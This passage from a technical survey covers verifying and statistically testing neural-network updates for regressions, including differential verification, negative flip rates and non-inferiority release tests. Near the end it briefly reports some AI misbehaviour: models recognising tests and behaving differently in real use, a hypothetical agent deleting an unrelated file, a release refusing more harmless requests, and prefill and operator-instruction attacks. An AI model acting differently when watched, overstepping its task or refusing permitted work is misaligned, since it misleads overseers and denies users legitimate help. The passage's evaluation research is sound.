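Suppose the old version of a neuron computes ReLU(x) and the new one computes ReLU(1.1x), where x is between −1 and 1. The old output is between 0 and 1, and the new output is between 0 and 1.1. From these two ranges alone, we can conclude only that the difference (old minus new) is between −1.1 and 1. Neither extreme can occur, because both versions receive the same x, and each extreme would require x to be 1 in one version and at most 0 in the other.

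Before the ReLU, the difference is x − 1.1x = −0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference is still at most 0.1 afterwards.

The next layer adds to the difference in two ways. It multiplies the existing difference by its weights, and its own weights may also have changed:

difference after = **A**_old × (difference before) + (**A**_old − **A**_new) × (new version's values) + (**b**_old − **b**_new)

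If the old version now multiplies by 2 and the new one by 2.1, the difference is at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.31 in size. Based on the separate ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere from −2.31 to 2.

### How VeryDiff works

VeryDiff, the tool built by Teuber and colleagues, describes ranges with zonotopes. In a zonotope, each value is a fixed number plus multiples of shared symbols that each vary between −1 and 1. Both networks use the same symbols for their inputs, so subtracting one network's values from the other's cancels much of the dependence on the input.

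ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend. For a neuron that may be on or off, the tool replaces the bend with a straight band. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and a new symbol represents the position within that band. The new version's band runs from 0.55x to 0.55x + 0.55 and has its own symbol. The two symbols do not cancel, so subtracting the zonotopes still gives a wide range.

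VeryDiff therefore computes a third zonotope, for the difference itself:

1. It starts with the same input region for both networks and a difference of zero.
2. At each set of weights, it updates the two networks' zonotopes exactly and the difference with the formula above.
3. At each ReLU, it looks at the pair of corresponding neurons. If both are always on, the difference stays the same. If one is always off, only the other contributes. In the remaining cases, where at least one neuron may switch and neither is always off, the tool puts a band around the difference.
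4. After the last layer, it reads off the largest possible difference. If this is below ε, the networks are ε-equivalent on the region.
5. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half along the input that it estimates matters most and repeats the procedure on both halves.

| Method | Range of ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.1x) |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −1.1 to 1 |
| Separate zonotopes, then subtraction | −0.6 to 0.55 |
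| Zonotope for the difference | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| True range | −0.1 to 0 |

Splitting the region helps because fewer neurons can switch on or off within a smaller region. Splitting is not guaranteed to settle every case eventually, so VeryDiff may run out of time without a result. Any proof it does report covers every input in the original region.

### Results on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues compared networks with pruned versions of themselves, from which they had removed some of the weights or units. They also trained some of the pruned networks further. The tests used ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, classifiers for the MNIST handwritten digits, and small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Physicists have a reason to prune the jet classifiers because they run under strict time limits.

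The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The speed-ups cover only cases that both tools solved.

| Networks | Property | VeryDiff proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| MNIST | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets | confidence-based | 77 | 18 | 324.5 |

The speed-up of more than 300 on the particle-jet networks is therefore a median over at most 18 cases. The MNIST figure may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 per cent of its MNIST running time refining bounds on individual neurons.

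Running VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope is a better test of the idea. With the third zonotope, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in about 15 times as many MNIST cases as without it. But VeryDiff found only 62 MNIST inputs that violated ε-equivalence, while α,β-CROWN found 110. An engineer who suspects a regression might do better to start with a tool that searches for such violations.

### Why Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

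The third zonotope slowed VeryDiff down when it checked Top-1 equivalence, which requires both versions to choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that any form of differential verification has this limitation.

In the earlier example, changing each score by 0.02 was enough to turn "cat" into "dog". A bound on the change rules this out only for inputs where the old version's chosen class has a large enough lead. Top-1 equivalence also covers the closest decisions, where the lead may be too small however tight the bound is.

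They therefore propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the new version to choose the same class only where the old version's confidence (the softmax probability of its chosen class) is at least δ. At that confidence, the chosen class's score before the softmax exceeds every other class's score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If each score changes by less than 0.5 in the new version, this gap shrinks by less than 1, so the class stays the same.

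The tool checks every input on which the old version has this lead. With two classes, these are exactly the inputs with confidence of at least δ. With ten classes, a lead of 2.2 over all the others can correspond to a confidence of only 50 per cent, so the check for δ = 0.9 is stricter than the definition. This difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

This property suits larger input regions than Top-1 equivalence does, because pruning nearly always changes some close decisions. On the particle-jet networks, the regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the inputs, rather than tiny neighbourhoods around chosen examples. For three networks, however, both tools could prove the property only for a confidence of at least 99.99999 per cent, which made those guarantees nearly empty.

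δ-Top-1 equivalence resembles conditional equivalence, but it uses the old version's confidence in place of its correctness. It therefore forbids the repair of a confident mistake and allows a regression on a question that the old version answered correctly but hesitantly. Teuber and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust the old network's confidence, since it is the reference. That trust is easier to justify if the network is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time.

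### Matching structure and network size

Differential verification pairs neurons by their position, so both networks need the same number of layers. If a layer is narrower in one network, the verifier can pad it with neurons that always output zero.

The paired neurons also need to have similar functions. If a developer swaps two neurons in a hidden layer along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function, but each of the two is now paired with the wrong neuron, and the differences between paired values may be as large as the values themselves. Two networks trained from different random weights are likely to have this problem in every layer.

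Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, used VeryDiff in an especially favourable setting, where the two versions of each network had identical weights but different activation functions. Their encryption scheme cannot compute a ReLU, so they replaced the activation functions with polynomials to run the networks on encrypted data. The networks had between 64 and 10,300 neurons, and some used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that polynomials approximate better.

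| Network | Activation | Outputs on real images | Proven maximum difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 neurons | GELU | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 neurons | ReLU | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, about 3,100 neurons | GELU | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |
| CIFAR-10, about 3,100 neurons | ReLU | −13.3 to 16.4 | 111.40 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. The last network in the table had an accuracy of 76.30 per cent with the ReLUs and 76.31 per cent with the polynomials. The proven bound of 111 is several times the range of outputs on real images. It has to cover every possible image, including ones that look like noise, but it is still almost useless to an engineer assessing this replacement. Kern and colleagues expect loose bounds on deeper networks such as modern image classifiers.

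Related tools that run one network on two similar inputs can handle networks of comparable size. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) handled networks up to 500 ReLU units wide or with six layers of 50 units, while the previous method managed 15 units. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds these tools compute by treating positive and negative differences at a neuron as separate cases, and tests this on 817 problems from ACAS Xu and small image classifiers.

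All these results concern feedforward networks and bounded input regions. None of them compares two language models, which are many orders of magnitude larger.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Differential verification starts after the new version exists, so a failed check may require retraining. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead look for a region of weights in which every update is acceptable. One motive is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which allows pre-planned changes to medical software if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

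Let θ be the list of all the network's current weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be a penalty for how the network handles input x with correct answer y, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight lists that contains θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ r for every θ′ in T.

E is the average over the inputs of the old task, and r is the highest error rate the developer will accept. If the current network's error rate is at most r, the set containing only θ qualifies, but it permits no update, so the aim is to find a large region.

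In practice, T is a box that gives every weight a lowest and a highest value. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if wx + b is positive, with w = 1 and b = 0, and that w ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and b from −0.5 to 0.5 in the box. For x = 2, the lowest possible score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so every classifier in the box outputs "yes". For x = 0.8, the lowest score is −0.1, so the method counts this example as a possible error.

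For a network with several layers, the program passes such ranges from layer to layer, which takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. It then enlarges the box step by step and applies a penalty if the possible error rate exceeds r.

To enforce the box, the developer trains on new data with any method and then moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. If training raises w to 1.8, the developer moves it back to 1.5. The guarantee holds even if the new data are malicious, because it depends only on the final weights. After several tasks, the weights must stay inside every task's box.

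The guarantee does not cover how well the network learns the new task, only how it performs on the old one. The largest box is not always the most useful, since it may leave room only in weights that hardly matter. In a test with handwritten digits, average accuracy on a second task was 20 per cent when the box was chosen for size alone, and 73 per cent when a small sample of the second task was used to help choose which weights should have room to move.

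### The statistical part of the guarantee

The average E runs over all inputs the old task could produce, and nobody can test them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it from N held-out examples and subtract a safety margin. If the penalty is between 0 and 1, the possible error rate on the examples must be at most

r − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

and the guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 1 − β. For β = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the box may therefore put at most 6.1 per cent of the examples at risk. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

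The examples must be independent draws from the old task. They must also not have influenced the choice of box, so a developer should not reuse examples that helped to enlarge it.

The box gives a stronger guarantee for individual held-out examples. If the ranges show that every network in the box answers an example correctly, no update inside the box can turn that example into a negative flip. The statistical margin is needed only to extend the result to inputs outside the sample.

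### From small networks to language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their boxes on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. The classifier learned the ten digits two at a time, and its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. They also used ResNet18, a larger image classifier, training the whole network on the first task and only the last layer after that.

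They also used language models from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies, but only to turn each text into a fixed list of numbers. They left these models unchanged and updated only a small linear classifier that used the numbers to detect, for example, hate speech. The boxes guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, but the certificate covers only updates to the classifier.

Updating all layers is harder because a small interval in an early layer can widen through the network into a very wide output range, so the method leaves early layers almost no room to change. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies certified regions to networks that learn from rewards and reports that the region can become conservative for larger networks and more complex environments.

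Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried a probabilistic bound for updates to a language model's own weights. They studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights during LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. At the start of a run, they made tiny changes to the weights and measured how the model's margin on each protected fact responded. These measurements predicted later changes in the margins, with correlations of at least 0.974.

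Predicting which facts the model would forget still failed. In the smallest model, forgetting required weight changes far beyond the range in which the measurements were reliable. A simplified bound on the probability of a margin falling below a threshold certified most facts, but it failed in 14 of 112 conditions. It failed only for facts whose response to training changed by at least as much as their margin's initial distance from the threshold.

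### Limiting the update one prediction at a time

A developer can also keep the old network in service and limit how far an update may change each prediction. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for networks that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The update adjusts values inside the old network, and a checker calculates how much the adjustment could harm the final prediction. The checker accepts the adjustment only if every class keeps at least e^(−H) times its old probability. Otherwise the program returns the old predictions.

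With H = 0.01, every class keeps at least 99 per cent of its old probability in every accepted prediction, whatever the correct answer is. But a class's probability could still rise from one in a million to about 1 per cent, and the chosen class can change if two classes were almost tied. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez therefore measured negative flips separately. In their main test, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.51 per cent of predictions were negative flips.

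With the checker, each call took 1.42 times as long as running the old network. A simpler method that corrected only the final output, within the same limit, took 1.25 times as long as the old network and achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement.

### Reusing old proofs

Verifiers often search through combinations of neurons that are on or off and record those that cannot occur. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse these records for later questions, which makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their proof that this is valid requires the network to stay the same and the later question to be narrower, for example about a smaller input region. It therefore does not cover reusing records from an old version of a model to verify a new one.

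An update can allow combinations of active neurons that were impossible in the old network. Suppose neuron A is on exactly when x > 0.1 and neuron B exactly when x < 0, so they are never on together. If retraining lowers A's threshold to −0.1, both are on for x between −0.1 and 0, and a verifier that relied on the old record of impossible combinations would skip this case. Methods for changed networks therefore use the old search only to choose where to start the new one.

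How well the original proof guides the search depends on the update. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that much of the proof still held after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Pruning changed the neurons' on-off patterns more, so the search took longer.

The verifier can also store and reuse a template, which is a set of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the network is sure to give the right answer. If the inputs in a later query produce only values inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer. The template remains valid when an update changes only the layers before it, but the verifier has to prove it again if a later layer changes.

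*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied when templates save time on a single network. Suppose a template sits after layer 3 of a seven-layer network, and making and checking it adds 5 per cent to the total work. If it settles half of the questions, it saves 0.5 × 4/7, or 29 per cent, of the work, and verification becomes about 1.3 times faster. If it settles only 5 per cent, it saves 3 per cent of the work, which is less than it adds, so verification becomes slower.

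Das and colleagues found that the share varied widely with the training method and the type of question. A template has to allow for every neuron that might switch in any of the questions it covers, so it becomes too broad to prove anything if different questions make different neurons switch. Their tool estimates the benefit in advance and skips templates when they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times faster than an existing template method.

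### One model in two programs

Companies also replace the program that runs a model while keeping its weights. A developer might train and test a language model with Hugging Face's Transformers library and then serve it to users with vLLM, which is faster. Both programs should compute the same function, but a mistake in either can change the answers without raising an error.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two such programs by recording the operations each performs and looking for steps that produce the same values. In the language model GPT-2, for example, one program stores a table of weights with the rows and columns swapped. Emerge detects this by comparing the numbers, then generates a candidate rule that the two programs' different multiplication commands give the same result once the rows and columns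 are swapped back.

Emerge checks each rule before using it. For example, cutting a table into pieces 512 columns wide is the same as cutting it into three equal parts only if the table has 1,536 columns, and a solver such as Z3 can prove the rule under that condition. Some operations, including vLLM's combined attention step, are too opaque for a solver, so Emerge tests them on random inputs instead. Once it has matched one pair of steps, it can match later steps that use their results, until it reaches the output.

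This method can handle large models because it compares formulas instead of bounding what a network might output. A rule found in one layer also applies to the next. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that the programs' developers confirmed.

A pass is weaker than a proof wherever it relies on random tests. It also applies to the mathematical function, not the exact digits, so rounding differences can still make the networks produce different text.

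The comparison depends on both programs loading the same weights. Retraining changes the weights, and no rule about multiplication can show that two different tables of weights give the same answers. If a release changes both the program and the weights, a developer can first run the old weights in both programs. Any large difference that appears only with the new weights is probably due to the retraining.

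## Measuring regression on test samples

A developer can run two versions of a model on the same sample of inputs however large the networks are, but the results support a weaker claim than a simulation certificate. The certificate covers every input sequence, whereas a typical statistical claim is that the new version's average score on one distribution of inputs is at most 2 points below the old version's. A procedure with a 5 per cent error rate will sometimes approve a version whose average is more than 2 points lower. Even when the claim is true, individual answers can get worse, because the claim concerns only the average.

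### Two definitions of the negative flip rate

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of *all* test items that flip from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu instead divide the number of these flips by the number of items the old version answered correctly.

In the earlier ten-item example, the old version answered six items correctly and the new one got two of those wrong. The rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent, by the first definition and 2/6, or 33 per cent, by the second. Dividing the first rate by the old version's accuracy gives the second. The gap is widest when the old version's accuracy is low. If the old version answers only 10 per cent of items correctly and the new version gets all of those wrong, the first rate is 10 per cent and the second is 100 per cent.

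### Flips in updates of open models

Sheng and Lu measured flips in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two multiple-choice tests, two mathematics tests and two programming tests. They treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was much stronger. The table gives results for the other five updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Score changes are in percentage points.

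| Update | MMLU-Pro score | Correct answers lost | GSM8K score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28%) | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (24%) |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27%) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
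| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

The change in score is a poor guide to the number of flips. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose by 14 points, but each update lost roughly a quarter or more of the old version's correct answers. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, Mistral's score rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved.

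Some of these losses may reflect lucky guesses by the old versions rather than lost ability. On GPQA, the other multiple-choice test, the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the updated versions got wrong between 29 and 47 per cent of the questions the old versions had answered correctly. The models also answered multiple-choice questions without working through them first, so the rates may be different for larger models that reason before answering.

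Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that could warn a user of a flip. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that did not flip, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's low confidence scored 82 to 85 per cent among questions that the old version had answered correctly, but a user doesn't normally know which questions those are. Over all questions, it scored 59 to 63 per cent.

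For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old version. For Gemma on one programming test, comparing the two versions caught 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while using the new version's confidence caught none. For Qwen 2 → 2.5 on school arithmetic, confidence caught 18 of 45 flips and the comparison caught 12. Catching flips does not always raise accuracy, because the old version also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a company would have to choose them in advance.

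### When the model is the judge

Companies and researchers also use language models to grade other systems, and an update can change the grades. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the model.

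With a prompt that requests a grade directly, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent and moving back lost 21.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe such figures as shares of the old version's correct grades, but their other results show that they are shares of all grades. The two losses differ by 15.1 points, and the share of correct grades rose by about the same amount, from roughly 23 to 38 per cent. Dividing each loss by the old version's accuracy gives the rate as Sheng and Lu define it:

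| Change of model | Loss as a share of all grades | Loss as a share of the old correct grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Llama 3.1 → 3 | 21.8% | about 57% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | about 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | about 5% |

The figure of 6.7 per cent therefore greatly understates the harm done by the update to Llama 3.1. Little was lost between the two Gemini versions, which came out within a few months of each other, so an update can also preserve nearly everything.

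The losses also depend on the prompt. With a second prompt, the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the grade is then calculated from those ratings. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the loss was 28.0 per cent of all grades with the first prompt and 11.5 per cent with the second. Overall accuracy fell by about 20 points with the first prompt but rose with the second. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the second prompt increased the loss from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent. A company that has tested an update with one prompt still has to test it with the others it uses.

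Commercial models can give different answers on repeated runs even at temperature 0. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, which rules out noise as the cause of the large changes in accuracy. It does not show how many individual grades would flip between two runs of the *same* version. Isolating the effect of an update would require subtracting those flips.

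### Showing that a new version is not worse

To decide on a release, a developer has to draw a conclusion about future inputs from the sample. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out a procedure for this that divides the inputs into slices, such as languages or types of customer, so that a gain on one slice cannot make up for a loss on another.

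1. The developer fixes the slices, the scoring, the tolerance ε for each slice and the acceptable error probability before seeing any test results.
2. Using separate development data, the developer chooses one candidate and makes no further changes to it.
3. Both versions answer the same fresh examples. The developer records the difference in score on each example, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard ones.
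4. A non-inferiority test checks each slice. The developer releases the candidate only if it passes on all of them.
5. Otherwise the old version stays in service. A second attempt needs new data.

A non-inferiority test passes a new version only when the data show that it is not worse by more than the tolerance. Let D be the measured average difference on a slice (new minus old), σ its standard error, and z = 1.645 for an error probability of 5 per cent. The test is easy to confuse with a rule that blocks a release only when the data prove harm:

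- **No harm detected:** release if D + zσ ≥ −ε.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if D − zσ ≥ −ε.

The two rules differ only in a sign, but when there are few examples, σ is large, so the first rule approves almost every candidate and the second almost none. Suppose a candidate is really 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and σ is 10 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the first rule approves it 56 per cent of the time and the second 0.08 per cent.

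Another simulated candidate was 2.2 points worse on one slice, where the tolerance was 2 points, and 8 points better on all others. Each slice had 512 examples.

| Rule | Harmful releases, 1 slice | Harmful releases, 32 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The second rule gets worse with more slices because it corrects for false alarms. With 32 slices, each test is run at a thirty-second of the 5 per cent level, so blocking a release takes stronger evidence. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction, because a candidate that is too weak on one slice must pass the test on that slice to be released. That happens at most 5 per cent of the time, however many other slices there are.

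This candidate was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance. With the same number of examples, the "no harm detected" rule would almost always have blocked a candidate that dropped 10 points. The simulation therefore shows only that the rule gives no protection near the tolerance.

Using the test data to search for a candidate does require a correction for the number of candidates tried. In another simulation, a developer tried 100 harmful candidates on 2,048 test examples each and released any that passed. Although each test had an error probability of 5 per cent, the developer released a harmful candidate 97.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 100 candidates reduced the rate of harmful releases to 3.0 per cent.

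Even the corrected guarantee does not mean that 95 per cent of released versions are safe. If every candidate a company tests is harmful, the procedure blocks at least 95 per cent of them, but every version it releases is harmful.

### What a guarantee costs

The non-inferiority test also blocks many good updates. With 512 examples per slice, as before, a simulated candidate that was 1 point better on every slice passed the exact test 96 per cent of the time with one slice, 69 per cent with eight and 24 per cent with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed nearly every time.

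Zhang and colleagues have not yet certified an upgrade of a real network. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, continued the training, and blended the old and new weights to produce candidate upgrades. The extra training used only the digits 0 to 4 in five runs and all ten digits in another five. The candidates from the all-digit runs were more accurate on average than the old networks, but all ten runs ended with the old network still in service.

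The reason was a lack of data. Each digit was a slice with 35 to 37 test examples. For scores between 0 and 1, the test they used relies on Hoeffding's inequality and subtracts a margin of

√(2 ln(1/α)/n)

from the measured difference, where α is the error probability and n the number of examples. For α = 0.05 and n = 36, the margin is 41 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, a candidate had to beat the old network by 38 points on each digit. The old networks were already about 95 per cent accurate overall, so on most digits even a perfect candidate would have failed.

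If the measured difference is zero, the margin must not exceed the tolerance, so n must be at least 2 ln(1/α)/ε². For ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, this is 2 × 2.996/0.0004, or about 15,000 examples per slice, and both versions must answer each one. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples.

Even 15,000 examples are not enough for reliable approval. If the two versions are equally good, the measured difference will be below zero about half the time, and the new version will then fail. By a formula from Zhang and colleagues, about 53,000 examples guarantee a 90 per cent chance of approval with one slice. With 32 slices, the figure is about 85,000 per slice, or 2.7 million in total.

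A less cautious test needs far fewer questions. Hoeffding's inequality allows for differences anywhere between −1 and 1, but when answers are either right or wrong, most differences between two versions are zero. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, for example, Llama 3.1 lost 277 of Llama 3's correct answers and gained about 259 new ones. The usual normal approximation gives a σ of 0.8 points, so the lower bound on the difference is −0.6 − 1.3 = −1.9 points. The update would just pass with a tolerance of 2 points, whereas Hoeffding's margin for the same 3,000 questions is 4.5 points. The approximation is reasonable for a sample of this size, but it does not strictly guarantee the 5 per cent error probability.

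The same update lost 29 per cent of the old version's correct answers. A non-inferiority test on average scores cannot protect a user who depends on those answers. To limit negative flips, the developer has to test their rate directly. Such a test is a statistical version of conditional equivalence. If 300 fresh examples contain no negative flip, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs produce one. This test needs little data, but each of the five updates would probably fail it, because all ten of their measured rates on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K are above 2 per cent, even when calculated as shares of all questions.

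### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail on the next, so the developer has to run every test task repeatedly. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report by a single author, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 85 per cent of runs. The tool calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85 per cent and fails if the whole interval is below it. If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of its test runs, the verdict depends on how many runs there were:

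| Runs | Successes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | just over 85% | pass |

Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per task. The report's own formula for two versions gives 215 runs of each to detect a drop from 90 to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of a miss. The developer can reuse the old version's runs, but at $5 to $15 per run, even 100 runs of the new version on each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

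The rule for judging a regression is also weaker than a non-inferiority test. A new version fails if its success rate drops significantly and the measured drop is at least 10 points. It passes if there is no significant drop and the sample was large enough to detect one of 10 points. This is the "no harm detected" rule with a minimum sample size, which makes large drops less likely to pass but still lets smaller ones through.

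When the true drop is 10 points, the measured drop will be below 10 points about half the time, and the verdict is then "inconclusive" or even "pass". So the report's theorem that a true drop of this size leads to a "fail" at least 90 per cent of the time cannot be right either. A developer using this rule should therefore treat "inconclusive" as a reason not to release.

Bhardwaj proposes several ways to test with fewer runs. One is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. By the report's formulas, it takes about 54 runs on average to decide this way whether an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time or only 80. Another is to compare summaries of how the agent works, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. In an experiment, this method detected 86 per cent of changes where comparing success rates detected none. But it can also flag a new version that uses different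 tools and still completes the task, so someone has to check whether each flagged change is a regression.

A success rate also does not show how the agent succeeded. An agent that repairs a program but deletes an unrelated file passes a test that checks only the repair. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, therefore recommend testing the whole record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. They also point out that no accepted standard exists for deciding when a set of agent tests is sufficient.

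### How developers compare their own releases

Frontier developers publish some comparisons with earlier versions in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, compares it with Sonnet 4.6 one measure at a time. In tests of cyber-related requests to its coding agent, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. It improved on most measures of alignment, including how well it resisted misuse and how rarely it took risky actions on its own initiative. It did slightly worse against attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer or the operator of the service gives it harmful instructions.

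This resembles a comparison by slices, but Anthropic released the model despite the regressions. Under Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a loss beyond the tolerance on either kind of attack should have kept Sonnet 4.6 in service. A company may reasonably decide that the gains outweigh the loss, or repair the loss in some other way. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app, so customers who use different instructions may not benefit.

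OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and on attacks written by human testers. The new model handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. Difficult prompts are good for testing safety but can be poor for finding regressions. If a developer collects prompts because the old version handled them badly, the set cannot contain negative flips, which are prompts that the old version handled well and the new one handles badly.

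OpenAI has also tested a method based on ordinary use, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded in advance how often it expected 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour to occur after release.

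According to a forum post of the same title, the method correctly predicted in 92 per cent of cases whether a behaviour would become more or less common, compared with 54 per cent for a set of challenging prompts. These figures cover only behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method estimates how often something goes wrong, so to count negative flips, OpenAI would also have to judge the old model's response at the same point in each conversation.

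### What a sample can miss

A sample is unlikely to contain very rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one input in a million, a developer would need to test about three million random inputs and get no dangerous answers. Testing with deliberately difficult prompts finds such failures sooner, but it cannot measure how often they occur in normal use.

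A regression can also affect a group of inputs that nobody defined as a slice. Suppose 1 per cent of users write in a certain dialect, and the new version's accuracy for them falls from 90 per cent to zero. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, which is within a tolerance of 2 points. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such undiscovered slices. It also would not have covered the extra spaces that caused trouble for Hossain and colleagues' retrained sentence classifier, unless someone had thought to test them.

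The guarantee also depends on people continuing to use the model in the same way. Suppose a new version is 2 points better at summaries, which make up 90 per cent of requests, and 8 points worse at translation, which makes up the other 10 per cent. The average rises by 1 point. If translation grows to 30 per cent of requests, the new version is 1 point worse on average than the old one. Testing the two tasks as separate slices would reveal the loss, but usage can also change within a slice. An update may cause this change, because users try more difficult tasks with a model they believe to be better, and conversations with the old version contain few of those tasks.

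Language models can often recognise a test, as Williams and colleagues note, and may behave differently in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

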